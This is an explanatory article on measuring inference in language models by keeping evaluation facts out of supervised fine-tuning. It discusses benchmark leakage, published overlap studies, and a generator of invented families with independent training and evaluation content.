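# Keeping Evaluation Facts Out of Supervised Fine-Tuning to Measure Inference in Language Models

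## Where a language model's correct answer can come from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question correctly because its developers trained it on that question, because the fact appeared in ordinary text it was trained on, or because it worked the answer out from other facts. To tell these cases apart, researchers keep evaluation facts out of supervised fine-tuning. They invent two independent sets of facts, train a model to answer questions about one set, and test it with questions about the other.

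### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the model and change the weights so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. Formally, they minimise

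L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text. The quantities are large: Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it can produce a correct fact without having learned to stop after it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

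Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that habit. It is further training of a pretrained model on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. When the input is a question and the output its correct answer, the example is a question-answer pair, or QA pair. As Lambert explains, SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers usually mask the question, so that only the answer counts:

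L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

with q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. Each step of SFT therefore raises the probability of one particular answer after one particular question. If the same question turns up later in a test, a correct reply may show only that this training worked.

A model can also get facts without training, from the prompt, which is the text a user supplies when the model runs. These facts don't change the model's weights and don't carry over to the next conversation.

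Researchers often write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), to keep track of where each fact is used. One triple can yield both a sentence and a QA pair. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for instance, uses a dataset of questions derived from triples in Wikipedia, including "What is the capital of France?", whose answer is "Paris". Triples also let researchers check whether a text states a fact or only another fact that implies it.

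### Four routes to one answer

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented a couple in which Gregory Joel Henderson is the husband of Noah Dylan Martinez. Suppose four models are asked "Who is the wife of Gregory Joel Henderson?" and all four answer "Noah Dylan Martinez".

One model had supervised exposure, meaning that its developers fine-tuned it on this question and its answer, perhaps in slightly different words. Another model never trained on such a question, but its pretraining text contained the sentence "Noah Dylan Martinez is the wife of Gregory Joel Henderson". Answering a question about a fact that the model has only read as plain text is called extraction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail to answer "In which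 city was Abraham Lincoln born?"

A model can also answer correctly when its training text never mentions a wife. If that text says that Gregory is the husband of Noah, it follows that Noah is the wife of Gregory. This is an implied fact, meaning that it appears in no training text but follows from one that does. Drawing such a conclusion from facts that are in the weights but not in the prompt is out-of-context reasoning. The remaining case is in-context inference about unseen entities, where neither name occurs anywhere in training. The prompt says that one person is the husband of the other and then asks about the wife, so the model has to make the same inference from the prompt.

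| Route | What training contained | What the prompt contains | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exposure | The question together with its answer | The question | Repeating a trained answer |
| Extraction | The wife sentence in ordinary text | The question | Retrieving a stated fact |
| Out-of-context reasoning | Only the husband sentence | The question | Retrieving the husband fact and reversing it |
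| In-context inference | Neither person | The husband sentence and the question | Reversing a fact in view |

Models can reach the same correct answer in different ways, and a test that counts correct answers gives them the same credit. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) contrasts out-of-context reasoning with learning from the prompt, and illustrates this with a chatbot that replies in German. The chatbot may do so because the prompt tells it to, or because it memorised a fine-tuning example that matches the prompt exactly. Or, if the prompt names only a fictitious company, it may have had to combine two fine-tuning documents, one linking the company to an AI called Pangolin and the other stating that Pangolin answers in German.

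A model that can answer by one route may fail by another. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name always came before the description. They then gave the model the description and tested for the name, and accuracy was close to zero. When they instead put the entire dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect on the same reversals. A good score with the facts in the prompt is therefore poor evidence about what a model can do with facts in its weights.

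A model can also answer correctly by luck, so researchers compare its score with that of a simple guessing strategy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, always guessing New York scores well when the question is which city a person works in, because so many of the employers are there.

### Exposure or extraction?

Early successes prompted interest in this question. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) took a model pretrained to fill gaps in text, fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs, and had it answer general-knowledge questions without reference text. The model performed competitively with systems that looked answers up. They attributed its answers to knowledge absorbed in pretraining.

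Later that year, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular question sets by hand. Between 28 and 34 percent of the test questions they sampled had a paraphrase with the same answer among the training questions, usually differing by a word or two. They then rescored existing systems. On one set, Natural Questions, a model from Roberts and colleagues with 11 billion weights answered 36.6 percent of all questions correctly. It scored 77.2 percent on questions with a duplicate in the training set and 9.4 percent on questions whose answers appeared nowhere among the training pairs. A smaller model, BART, scored 67.6 percent and 0.8 percent on the same two groups.

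Not all of that drop comes from a lack of exposure. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and public figures, appear less often in the subset without overlap, so its questions are probably harder in other ways too. The comparison shows that repetition can account for much of an overall score, but it cannot measure the effect exactly.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked how language models come to answer factual questions correctly. A model that gives Abraham Lincoln's birthday, for example, might rely on "exposure to similar questions during training (i.e., cheating)", or it might have learned to extract the date from sources such as a Wikipedia article. They argued that it is unclear which explanation holds for models trained on internet data, because the web contains both biographies of Lincoln and quizzes about him.

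Allen-Zhu and Li considered deleting the quiz questions and retraining, but saw no point at which it would be safe to stop deleting, since a filter would also have to catch related questions ("Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?"), more complex ones in French, and versions with broken grammar. Later measurements support their concern. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for items that match a test problem in content but are worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about three quarters of the problems in a harder set, CodeForces. They then ran several developers' published filters on the matches, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent. These are programming problems, not questions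 of fact, but the same weakness applies to both because the usual filters look for shared strings of characters or words, and a paraphrase need not share any.

Developers now also deliberately train models on question-and-answer material well before SFT. Ettinger and colleagues added a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning that included QA pairs another model wrote from Wikipedia passages. They also found complete test or validation sets of well-known benchmarks in some of the source datasets, and removed them by matching word sequences. A current "base" model has usually been trained on many questions and answers already, and outsiders seldom know which ones.

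To test whether a model can infer from "A is B's husband" that B is A's wife, a researcher must also know that the second fact was never stated in the training data. If the couple is real and even slightly famous, the web will state both facts many times. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) observe in *FictionalQA* that even counting how often a given fact occurs in training is very difficult.

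### Why researchers invent their facts

Invented facts remove most of this uncertainty, because whoever makes up a person also decides every sentence that mentions them. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of 100,000 imaginary people and fine-tuned on questions about only some of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a language model write news reports, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about events that never happened. They distinguish reproducing a passage word for word from what they call factual memorisation, which they test by asking about facts the model has seen only in documents. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only questions that a strong model could not answer without seeing the documents.

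Lampinen and colleagues went further by replacing real words with nonsense ones. In one of their datasets, dogs are "gruds" and mammals are "abmes", which keeps the structure of real knowledge without overlapping with a model's pretraining data. On two simpler nonsense datasets, a model without the extra training scored near chance, as expected if it had not learned the answers elsewhere.

This kind of control has drawbacks. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words may interfere somewhat with a model's reasoning over long prompts, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that text built from templates is less varied than natural writing. Such experiments are better at showing which routes a model can take to a correct answer, and under what conditions, than how often a commercial chatbot takes each one.

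### The rule

Inventing the facts does not by itself exclude supervised exposure. A researcher could still fine-tune on the test questions by accident, or on rewordings of them. Zhu and colleagues state the safeguard in a recent and explicit form. They generate two batches of invented families independently of each other. The training content consists of the facts and texts about which the model will also receive QA pairs. The evaluation content consists of the facts and texts on which they pose the test questions. Writing D for a body of text and QA(D) for the question-answer pairs made from it, the scheme is

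- pretraining text: D_train together with D_eval
- fine-tuning examples: QA(D_train)
- QA(D_eval): empty.

The rule is to make no QA pairs from the evaluation content. Zhu and colleagues say that this "avoids target leakage", which occurs when training data contains information about a test answer that the test assumes the model lacks. They say that performance under this rule reflects "inference rather than supervised exposure".

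The test requires both fine-tuning on QA pairs about the training families and pretraining on the evaluation texts. Without the QA pairs, the model might fail only because it had not learned to answer questions. Gregory Joel Henderson appears only in the evaluation texts, so if pretraining left them out, the model could correctly say whom he married only by guessing or by using a fact supplied in the prompt.

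The word "inference" in the quoted phrase doesn't describe every correct answer, because the rule rules out only one of the four routes to one. A model that has read the husband sentence can answer by extraction when asked who the husband of Noah Dylan Martinez is, and Zhu and colleagues class such questions as tests of memory. The question about the wife tests reasoning only if the wife sentence is also missing from the evaluation texts, so their method also drops one direction of each family relation from those texts. Withholding QA pairs controls only what the model has practised answering, so researchers have to control what it has read separately.

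A model can therefore have seen a fact many times even if that fact was kept out of fine-tuning. In one setting used by Zhu and colleagues, with 2,000 training families, ten differently worded paragraphs describe each evaluation family, and the best model went through the whole pretraining corpus about 2,000 times. It had therefore read a description of each evaluation family roughly 20,000 times before it was tested on that family.

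## How question-answer pairs leak the answers to a test

The word "leakage" comes from data mining, which searches large datasets for predictive patterns. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), define it as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". One example is from the KDD Cup 2008, a contest on early breast cancer detection. Perlich, Melville and colleagues, in *Breast Cancer Identification*, list predictive information in the patient identifier among the most important parts of their winning entry. An identifier only labels a record, so a program that uses it can win the contest without being any better at finding tumours in new patients.

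Which information a model may legitimately use depends on the purpose of the prediction, so Kaufman and colleagues start from an explicit modelling goal. In fine-tuning, the target is the answer to a test question, and the same QA pair can leak in one study and be harmless in another, depending on what the model is assumed not to know. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a list of 64 random codes and then asked it for those codes. Since the codes were random, the model could know them only from training, so its score measured how many it had memorized. If a researcher offered that score as evidence of inference, the same training questions would be a leak.

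Kaufman and colleagues recommend a "learn-predict separation", which keeps a model's training material separate from the material it has to predict. Zhu and colleagues' rule separates the two only partially, because their model is still pretrained on the evaluation texts.

### From copied questions to shared names

Suppose a test asks "Who is the wife of Gregory Joel Henderson?" and expects the answer "Noah Dylan Martinez". The table lists question-answer pairs that could leak something about this answer, from most to least obvious.

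| What the pair shares with the test | Question in the pair | Answer in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Who is the wife of Gregory Joel Henderson? | Noah Dylan Martinez |
| The meaning of the question | Who serves as Gregory Joel Henderson's wife? | Noah Dylan Martinez |
| The fact, asked in the other direction | Noah Dylan Martinez is the wife of who? | Gregory Joel Henderson |
| Only the answer | Raymond Clayton Morris is the friend of who? | Noah Dylan Martinez |
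| Only a person in the question | What is the job of Gregory Joel Henderson? | Voice actor |

Copied questions still turn up in recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by giving each one a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80.1 percent of GSM8K (mathematics problems). When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place among the four to last.

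This fall reflects how many questions leaked, so it is a poor guide to how much the leak helped. The corrected score on OpenBookQA is 14.20, but only 14.6 percent of the questions had not leaked, so the model must have answered about 97 percent of the unleaked questions correctly. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 92 percent on leaked questions and 86 percent on the others. The model may have been able to solve most of these problems anyway. It may also have trained on some that the researchers did not count as leaked, since they counted only questions it reproduced completely and exactly.

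Duplicates can also arise by chance when a program generates both training and test questions from a small stock of people, places and events. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in one task from bAbI, a collection of very short generated stories with questions, 23.2 percent of the test samples also appear in the training set. In another bAbI task, 80.2 percent of the test samples match a training sample in both the question and the sentences needed to answer it. A later dataset, StepGame, has an overlap of 1.09 percent, all of it among the simplest puzzles, which have few distinct versions.

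Paraphrases are harder to find, and some researchers use them on purpose. The test in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) includes one question for each of the 126 facts in the fine-tuning set, worded to share no words with the original question except essential names. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has retained a fact beyond one wording, but it would not show whether the model can extract a fact from plain text, because every answer was already a fine-tuning target.

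Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MBPP, a set of programming exercises, exact copies raised accuracy from 46.4 percent to 63.0 percent on the copied half but only to 48.8 percent on the other. The exposure gap, which is accuracy on questions with trained pairs minus accuracy on equivalent questions without them, was about 14 points. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose from 66.0 percent to 87.9 percent on the copied half and 87.3 percent on the other. Almost none of that gain can come from leaked answers, because the model improved about as much on problems it had not trained on. Reworded versions of the MuSR problems had nearly the same effect as exact copies.

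A pair that asks for the tested fact in the other direction also leaks, because it contains a fact that the test assumes the model has never read. It may barely raise the score, though, because language models that write from left to right often fail to use a fact in the opposite order to the one they learned. When Zhu and colleagues wrote the relations between people in one order only, accuracy was far lower on questions in the opposite order. Accuracy was nearly equal in the two orders for facts about jobs, which they wrote both ways.

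The last two kinds of pair in the table don't contain the tested fact. The pair about Raymond trains the model to give "Noah Dylan Martinez" as an answer, and a model that has practised a limited set of answers can do fairly well by choosing among them. The pair about Gregory's job gives the model practice in recalling facts when a question contains his name, which might make other facts about him easier to recall too, though the effect is probably smaller than that of a pair whose answer is Noah.

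### Why pairs about stated facts must go too

It might seem enough to withhold pairs about the implied fact, that Noah is Gregory's wife. The evaluation text already contains the sentence "Gregory is the husband of Noah", so a pair about that sentence adds no new fact. One such pair asks "Gregory is the husband of who?" and has the answer "Noah". Fine-tuning on it raises the first of these probabilities, and the test depends on the second:

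- trained: p(Noah | Gregory is the husband of who?)
- tested: p(Noah | Who is the wife of Gregory?)

Both questions contain Gregory's name and have the correct answer "Noah". They differ mainly in the relation word. The same weights determine the probability of answering "Noah" to each question, so training that raises one probability is likely to raise the other.

The design of the invented families makes this worse. In each family of three, the first person has a family relation to the second, and the second has a symmetric relation, such as friendship, to the third. The text therefore links Gregory to only one other person. After training on the husband pair, a model could ignore the words "husband" and "wife", answer "Noah" whenever a question asks for someone connected with Gregory, and be right every time. It could do this without knowing that a husband's spouse can be his wife, which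 is the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

The pair is a leak even though the model was always allowed to read the husband sentence. The test requires that the model has never seen the wife sentence and has never been trained to answer a question about Gregory with Noah's name. The pair supplies that training, so it does part of what the model was supposed to do on its own. Reading the husband sentence may also create some association between the two names. Withholding QA pairs can't remove that association, but it can ensure that the model has never practised turning it into an answer.

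Keeping the pair that asks about the marriage from Noah's side, "Who is the husband of Noah?" with the answer "Gregory", would train the step from Noah to Gregory. That step is less useful for the question about Gregory's wife, but Zhu and colleagues also test the implied fact in that direction. Each pair about the stated fact therefore trains a step that one of their test questions needs.

| Pair about the stated fact | Step it trains | Test question that needs the same step |
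|---|---|---|
| Gregory is the husband of who? Noah | From Gregory to Noah | Who is the wife of Gregory? |
| Who is the husband of Noah? Gregory | From Noah to Gregory | Noah is the wife of who? |

The leak is even more direct for symmetric relations. The evaluation text states that Raymond is the friend of Noah, and the test asks "Who is the friend of Raymond?" A question-answer pair about the stated fact would ask "Raymond is the friend of who?" The answer to both is Noah, and most readers would call the questions paraphrases. A filter that removed only pairs about implied facts would keep this pair, because the evaluation text states the fact directly.

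The remaining pairs are about jobs and have no bearing on who married whom. But Zhu and colleagues also test extraction by asking about the jobs of people in the evaluation families, and pairs about those jobs would give away the answers.

Leaving out all of these pairs does little harm, because the model can learn how to answer questions from the training families, each of which supplies seven pairs covering the same kinds of relation. Zhu and colleagues make no pairs from the evaluation content, so their experiments don't show how much such pairs would have raised the scores. The argument for excluding them is based instead on what fine-tuning trains a model to do.

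### Overlap in public question sets

Public benchmarks had these problems before anyone built datasets about invented families. Lewis and colleagues studied Natural Questions and WebQuestions, whose questions come from search queries, and TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites. The creators of each dataset had split its questions at random into training and test sets. No question appeared in both sets in exactly the same words, but many people ask the same thing in slightly different words.

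Lewis and colleagues measured how often test answers and test questions overlapped with the training data. A program checked whether each test answer also appeared among the training answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. They used human annotators to compare questions because automatic methods miss paraphrases and report false ones. They drew 1,000 test questions from each set and, for each one, collected up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. Three expert annotators then decided whether any of these was a paraphrase with the same answer. Two annotators judged 100 examples separately and agreed on 93 percent of them.

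| Question set | Test questions with a paraphrase in training (%) | Test answers also in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 71.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 57.9 |

In a typical match, the test question was "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training question was "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 matches, 81 were about this close. Five took more understanding to recognise. One of these paired a question about the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived with a question about an English island that shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

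Lewis and colleagues used the annotations to break down the scores. The figures below are the percentages of answers on Natural Questions that exactly matched a reference answer.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

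T5-11B, the 11-billion-weight model from Roberts and colleagues, scored 77.2 percent on test questions that have a paraphrase in the training set. About a third of the test questions do, so they account for roughly 25 points of its overall score of 36.6 percent. Having only the answer in the training set also helped BART, which scored 10.2 percent when the answer had occurred with some other question and almost nothing when it had not occurred at all.

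The nearest-neighbour system in the last row finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. It has no text to extract facts from and no way to combine them, so its score of 26.7 percent shows how far a system can get on this benchmark by looking up old questions. BART scores slightly less, so its total is no evidence that it learned any facts from its pretraining text. This doesn't prove that BART works by lookup, but BART's scores follow the same pattern as the nearest-neighbour system's in every column.

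The zero in the last column follows from the design, because a system that can return only training answers must fail when the right answer isn't among them. T5-11B scored 9.4 percent in that column, which is the best sign in the table that it drew on something other than its training pairs. This evidence is slightly weakened because T5-11B had also trained on development questions that Lewis and colleagues left out of their overlap check.

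Even a system that can look things up scores lower on new questions. Fusion-in-Decoder, which retrieves 100 Wikipedia documents before it answers, scored 71.3 percent on questions repeated from the training data and 34.5 percent when neither the question nor the answer was repeated. Either it relied on its training pairs despite having the retrieved text, or the new questions were harder, as their shortage of common answers suggests.

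### When a model writes questions from the test documents

The duplicates in Natural Questions arose because people happen to ask similar things. More recently, overlap has also come from using language models to write training material from the documents that the test covers. Cho and colleagues work on "knowledge injection", or training a model on a document so that it can later answer questions about it without the document in its prompt. For each of 20 scientific papers from the question set QASPER, they trained a model on questions about the paper, using answers from a copy of the model that had access to it. They then tested the trained model on the same paper without providing the text.

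SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.148 to 0.485, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The study's own training method reached 0.558, and the original model scored 0.764 with the paper in its prompt. These scores are relevant to someone who wants a model to answer questions about a company's manuals, since it doesn't matter there if a user's question resembles a training question. But they would be a misleading measure of what a model learns from reading a document, because the model practised answering questions about each document before the test.

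Having a different author write the test questions doesn't solve this. Suppose a document contains 200 facts that a question could ask about, and a model writes 400 training questions, each about a fact chosen at random. The expected share of facts with at least one training question is

1 − (1 − 1/200)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If someone who has never seen the training questions then writes a test question about a randomly chosen fact, there is an 87 percent chance that the model has already trained on that fact. The real figure could well be higher, since anyone who writes questions about a paper is likely to ask about its main findings.

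Some researchers compare the wording of the two sets of questions. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared 110 test questions with 174 QA pairs generated automatically from the training videos. No test question reached a similarity of 0.8 with any training question on any of four measures. *CHIMERA* (2026), which introduces a set of machine-written reasoning problems, reports that they share no run of eight words with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. These results make copied questions unlikely, but they don't show whether two questions ask for the same fact. For example, "Gregory Joel Henderson is the husband of who?" and "Who is the wife of Gregory Joel Henderson?" share seven of their nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.78, and would pass both checks.

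Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much a small share of machine-generated variants in the training data can raise a score. They took 10,000 ordinary SFT examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded MuSR problems, four for each of 125 test problems. They estimate that reworded test items occur naturally at the same rate in Olmo 3's training data. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on those 125 problems than a model trained without the variants, and 11.4 points higher on 125 other MuSR problems. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the gains were 13.2 and 9.9 points. Most of the inflation thus came from practice with this type of problem, and only a few points came from having seen a version of the particular problem.

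Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question, even when the wording differed. They used a similarity search to find candidate matches and a language model to judge whether each pair asked for the same fact. On the remaining Natural Questions test set, SFT changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.15 to 29.45 percent and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 21.42 to 23.67 percent, although accuracy on the training questions rose quickly. Both models could already answer questions, so SFT helped little once the training data no longer contained the test answers.

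SFT helped more on another set, PopQA, where it added about 4.7 to 6 points for the three models Yang and colleagues tested. A filter that works by fact leaves in questions that share only an answer or a name, and these may account for some of that gain. Training could still help with the Natural Questions items that remained after filtering. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours the correct ones, raised Llama-3.1-8B to 46.39 percent on the same test.

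## Generating training and evaluation content independently

Yang and colleagues used existing question sets, so they had to search for shared facts before removing them. Researchers who invent their facts can avoid most of that search by having a program generate the evaluation facts independently of the training facts. Zhu and colleagues describe such a program in enough detail that a reader can follow one family through every step.

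### The family generator

The program builds one family of three people at a time, in these steps:

1. Draw three names. Each has a first, a middle and a last part, and each part comes from its own list of 100, so there are 100³ = 1,000,000 possible full names.
2. Draw three jobs from a list of 300 real occupations.
3. Choose one of three inverse pairs (father/son, husband/wife, uncle/niece) to link the first person with the second, and one of three symmetric relations (friend, brother, spouse) to link the second with the third.
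4. Write seven triples: two for the inverse pair, two for the symmetric relation and three for the jobs.
5. If this is an evaluation family, delete one direction of each relation, which leaves five triples.
6. Turn each triple into a sentence, using one of four sentence forms at random.
7. Shuffle the sentences into a paragraph.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 until there are K paragraphs about the family.

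The program does this for N training families and 500 evaluation families. For one training family, it drew the names Edward Dane Burke, Gabriel Bode Arnold and Michael Brett Ferguson, the pair husband/wife and the relation "friend". The table shows how the seven triples appear in one of the finished paragraphs, with names shortened to first names and the sentences in their original order.

| | Triple | Sentence | Kept in an evaluation family? |
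|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Edward, husband, Gabriel) | Edward serves as Gabriel's husband. | Yes |
| 2 | (Gabriel, wife, Edward) | Gabriel is the wife of Edward. | No |
| 3 | (Gabriel, friend, Michael) | Gabriel serves as Michael's friend. | Yes |
| 4 | (Michael, friend, Gabriel) | Michael acts in the role of friend to Gabriel. | No |
| 5 | (Edward, job, project manager) | Edward is employed as a project manager. | Yes |
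| 6 | (Gabriel, job, consultant) | Gabriel is employed as a consultant. | Yes |
| 7 | (Michael, job, entertainment manager) | Michael works as an entertainment manager. | Yes |

The program assigns names without regard to sex, so a model can't use a name to guess a relation. For example, Gabriel can be Edward's wife. The program's rules are also simpler than those of real families, since a father's child is always a son and an uncle always has a niece. A model with no other training can learn these rules only from the training families, because each evaluation family shows only one direction of a relation.

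Zhu, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Controlled Study for Memorization and Emergence of Relational Semantics in LLMs*, a shorter conference version of the work, that a training family allows 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations of wording, since each of its seven sentences has four forms. An evaluation family allows 4⁵ = 1,024. Most of the experiments use only K = 10 of these combinations, but the chance that a given form of a fact never appears is still only (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. With K = 1, every fact would appear in a single wording, and the model could memorise the sentence without being able to use the fact in any other form.

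In symbols, the text for either kind of family is

D = {Shuffle(f_τ(Tₙᵢ) for every i in I) : n = 1, …, N and k = 1, …, K},

where Tₙᵢ is triple i of family n, f_τ is one of the four sentence forms, and the program draws τ anew for every sentence. The two kinds of text differ in the set I, which is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} for training families and {1, 3, 5, 6, 7} for evaluation families. For the evaluation families, N is always 500.

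Zhu and colleagues then pretrain a model from scratch, usually one with 12 layers, on both kinds of text together. With N = 2,000 and K = 10, the corpus has 20,000 training paragraphs and 5,000 evaluation paragraphs, about 2 million tokens. The number of evaluation families stays at 500 as N grows, so their share of the paragraphs falls from 20 percent at N = 2,000 to 0.5 percent at N = 100,000, where the model has to retain them among fifty times as much other text.

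After pretraining, the program turns each of the seven triples in a training family into a question-answer pair, which makes 14,000 pairs at N = 2,000. The pairs for Edward's family include "Who holds the relation of husband to Gabriel Bode Arnold?" with the answer "Edward Dane Burke", and "What does Michael Brett Ferguson work as?" with the answer "entertainment manager". Gregory Joel Henderson's family goes through the same steps as Edward's up to pretraining, except that its paragraphs have five sentences instead of seven. The program makes no question-answer pairs from this family.

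The test questions come instead from Gregory's family and the other 499 evaluation families. Each family has two stated relations, three jobs and two deleted triples, which gives 1,000 questions about stated relations, 1,500 about jobs and 1,000 about implied relations. Zhu and colleagues ask each question in two word orders. They also draw another batch of families, without jobs, that appear only in test prompts.

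### Why independent draws work

Write F_eval for the evaluation facts and D_SFT for the fine-tuning set. The reasoning behind the design then comes down to one equation:

I(F_eval; D_SFT) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two random quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

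where the sum runs over all possible values x and y. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the sum is 0.

The equation holds for this generator because the program makes D_SFT from the training facts and random choices of wording, none of which depend on the evaluation facts. The test question gives no clue to whom Gregory married, because the program draws Noah's name without regard to Gregory's. Even someone with the whole fine-tuning set, the question, unlimited time and a full description of the program could therefore do no better than the best blind guess.

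A model can get information about the evaluation facts from the fine-tuning set, the pretraining text or the prompt. The fine-tuning set and the training paragraphs in the pretraining text contain none, because they were generated independently of those facts. If the model scores further above the guessing rate than luck would explain, the information must have come from the evaluation paragraphs in the pretraining text or from the prompt.

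Fine-tuning can still raise the score a great deal by teaching the model how to answer a question and, through the training families, that a husband's partner is his wife. This is consistent with the equation, which treats the generator's rules as fixed and known. The equation applies only to what changes between draws, such as who is married to whom and who has which job.

This condition seldom holds for real people. Even if a researcher randomly splits real biographies into training and evaluation sets, the training set still shows which jobs are common, which cities are large, and which surnames are frequent in which countries. A model can use these patterns to guess facts about people who don't appear in its training data.

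### What a blind guess can score

The guessing rate is the accuracy of the best strategy that uses no information about the particular case. If p(a) is the probability that a is the correct answer, the guessing rate is the largest value of p(a). When there are m equally likely answers, it is 1/m.

Zhu and colleagues' program draws names and jobs uniformly, so blind guesses are rarely right. A job question has 300 equally likely answers, so a model guessing blindly would get about 5 of the 1,500 job questions right. A question about a person has a million possible answers, so a model guessing blindly at the 500 questions about implied inverse relations would get at least one right in only about one test out of 2,000.

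Skewed answers raise the guessing rate. Suppose the program made 30 percent of people teachers and spread the rest evenly over the other 299 jobs. Always answering "teacher" would then score 30 percent, which is 90 times the 1/300 expected if all jobs were equally common. A model could learn to do this from question-answer pairs about other people, even with evaluation facts that were independent of the fine-tuning set. A researcher who compared the score with 1/300 would wrongly conclude that the model had learned something from the evaluation text. If fathers were more often teachers than uncles, the best guess would also depend on the question, and each kind of question would need its own guessing rate.

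Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem when the correct option is often in the same position. *ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about promoting films, games and music. It shuffles the four options so that the correct one falls about equally often in each position, which puts the guessing rate near 25 percent. It also reports macro-F1, which scores each possible answer separately and averages the scores, so a model gains little by repeating one answer. On questions about the profitability of games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.1 percent on accuracy and 13.8 percent on macro-F1. A model that always picked the same option would score about 25 and 10 percent, so Gemini probably favoured one option heavily.

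A model that has read the evaluation text may know something relevant to a question without being able to make the inference. The table shows how well such a model could guess the name of Gregory's wife, depending on how much it knows from that text.

| What the model has learned from the evaluation text | Names left to choose from | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
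| The names of the people in it | about 1,500 | 0.07% |
| Which three people appear together | 2 | 50% |

A score of 40 percent on such questions would be overwhelming evidence that the model had used the evaluation text, but the model could score higher by naming one of the other two people in Gregory's family at random.

### When independent draws produce the same name

Two sets of names sampled independently can still overlap, because two independent draws from the same million names can produce the same name. Zhu and colleagues treat independence as a guarantee against overlap, writing that they sample names independently for the different kinds of family, "so entity sets do not overlap".

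The 500 evaluation families contain 1,500 names, and the program draws 3N names for the training families. The expected number of evaluation names that also occur in a training family is

1,500 × [1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)³ᴺ].

| Training families (N) | Names drawn for them | Expected shared names | Evaluation families with at least one shared name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 9 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 60,000 | 87 | 16% |
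| 100,000 | 300,000 | 389 | 59% |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 677 | 83% |

Even at N = 2,000, the chance of no overlap is about 1 in 8,000. These figures apply only if the program keeps repeated names. Rejecting them would bring the overlap to zero, but neither of the group's two descriptions of the program includes a step that does this.

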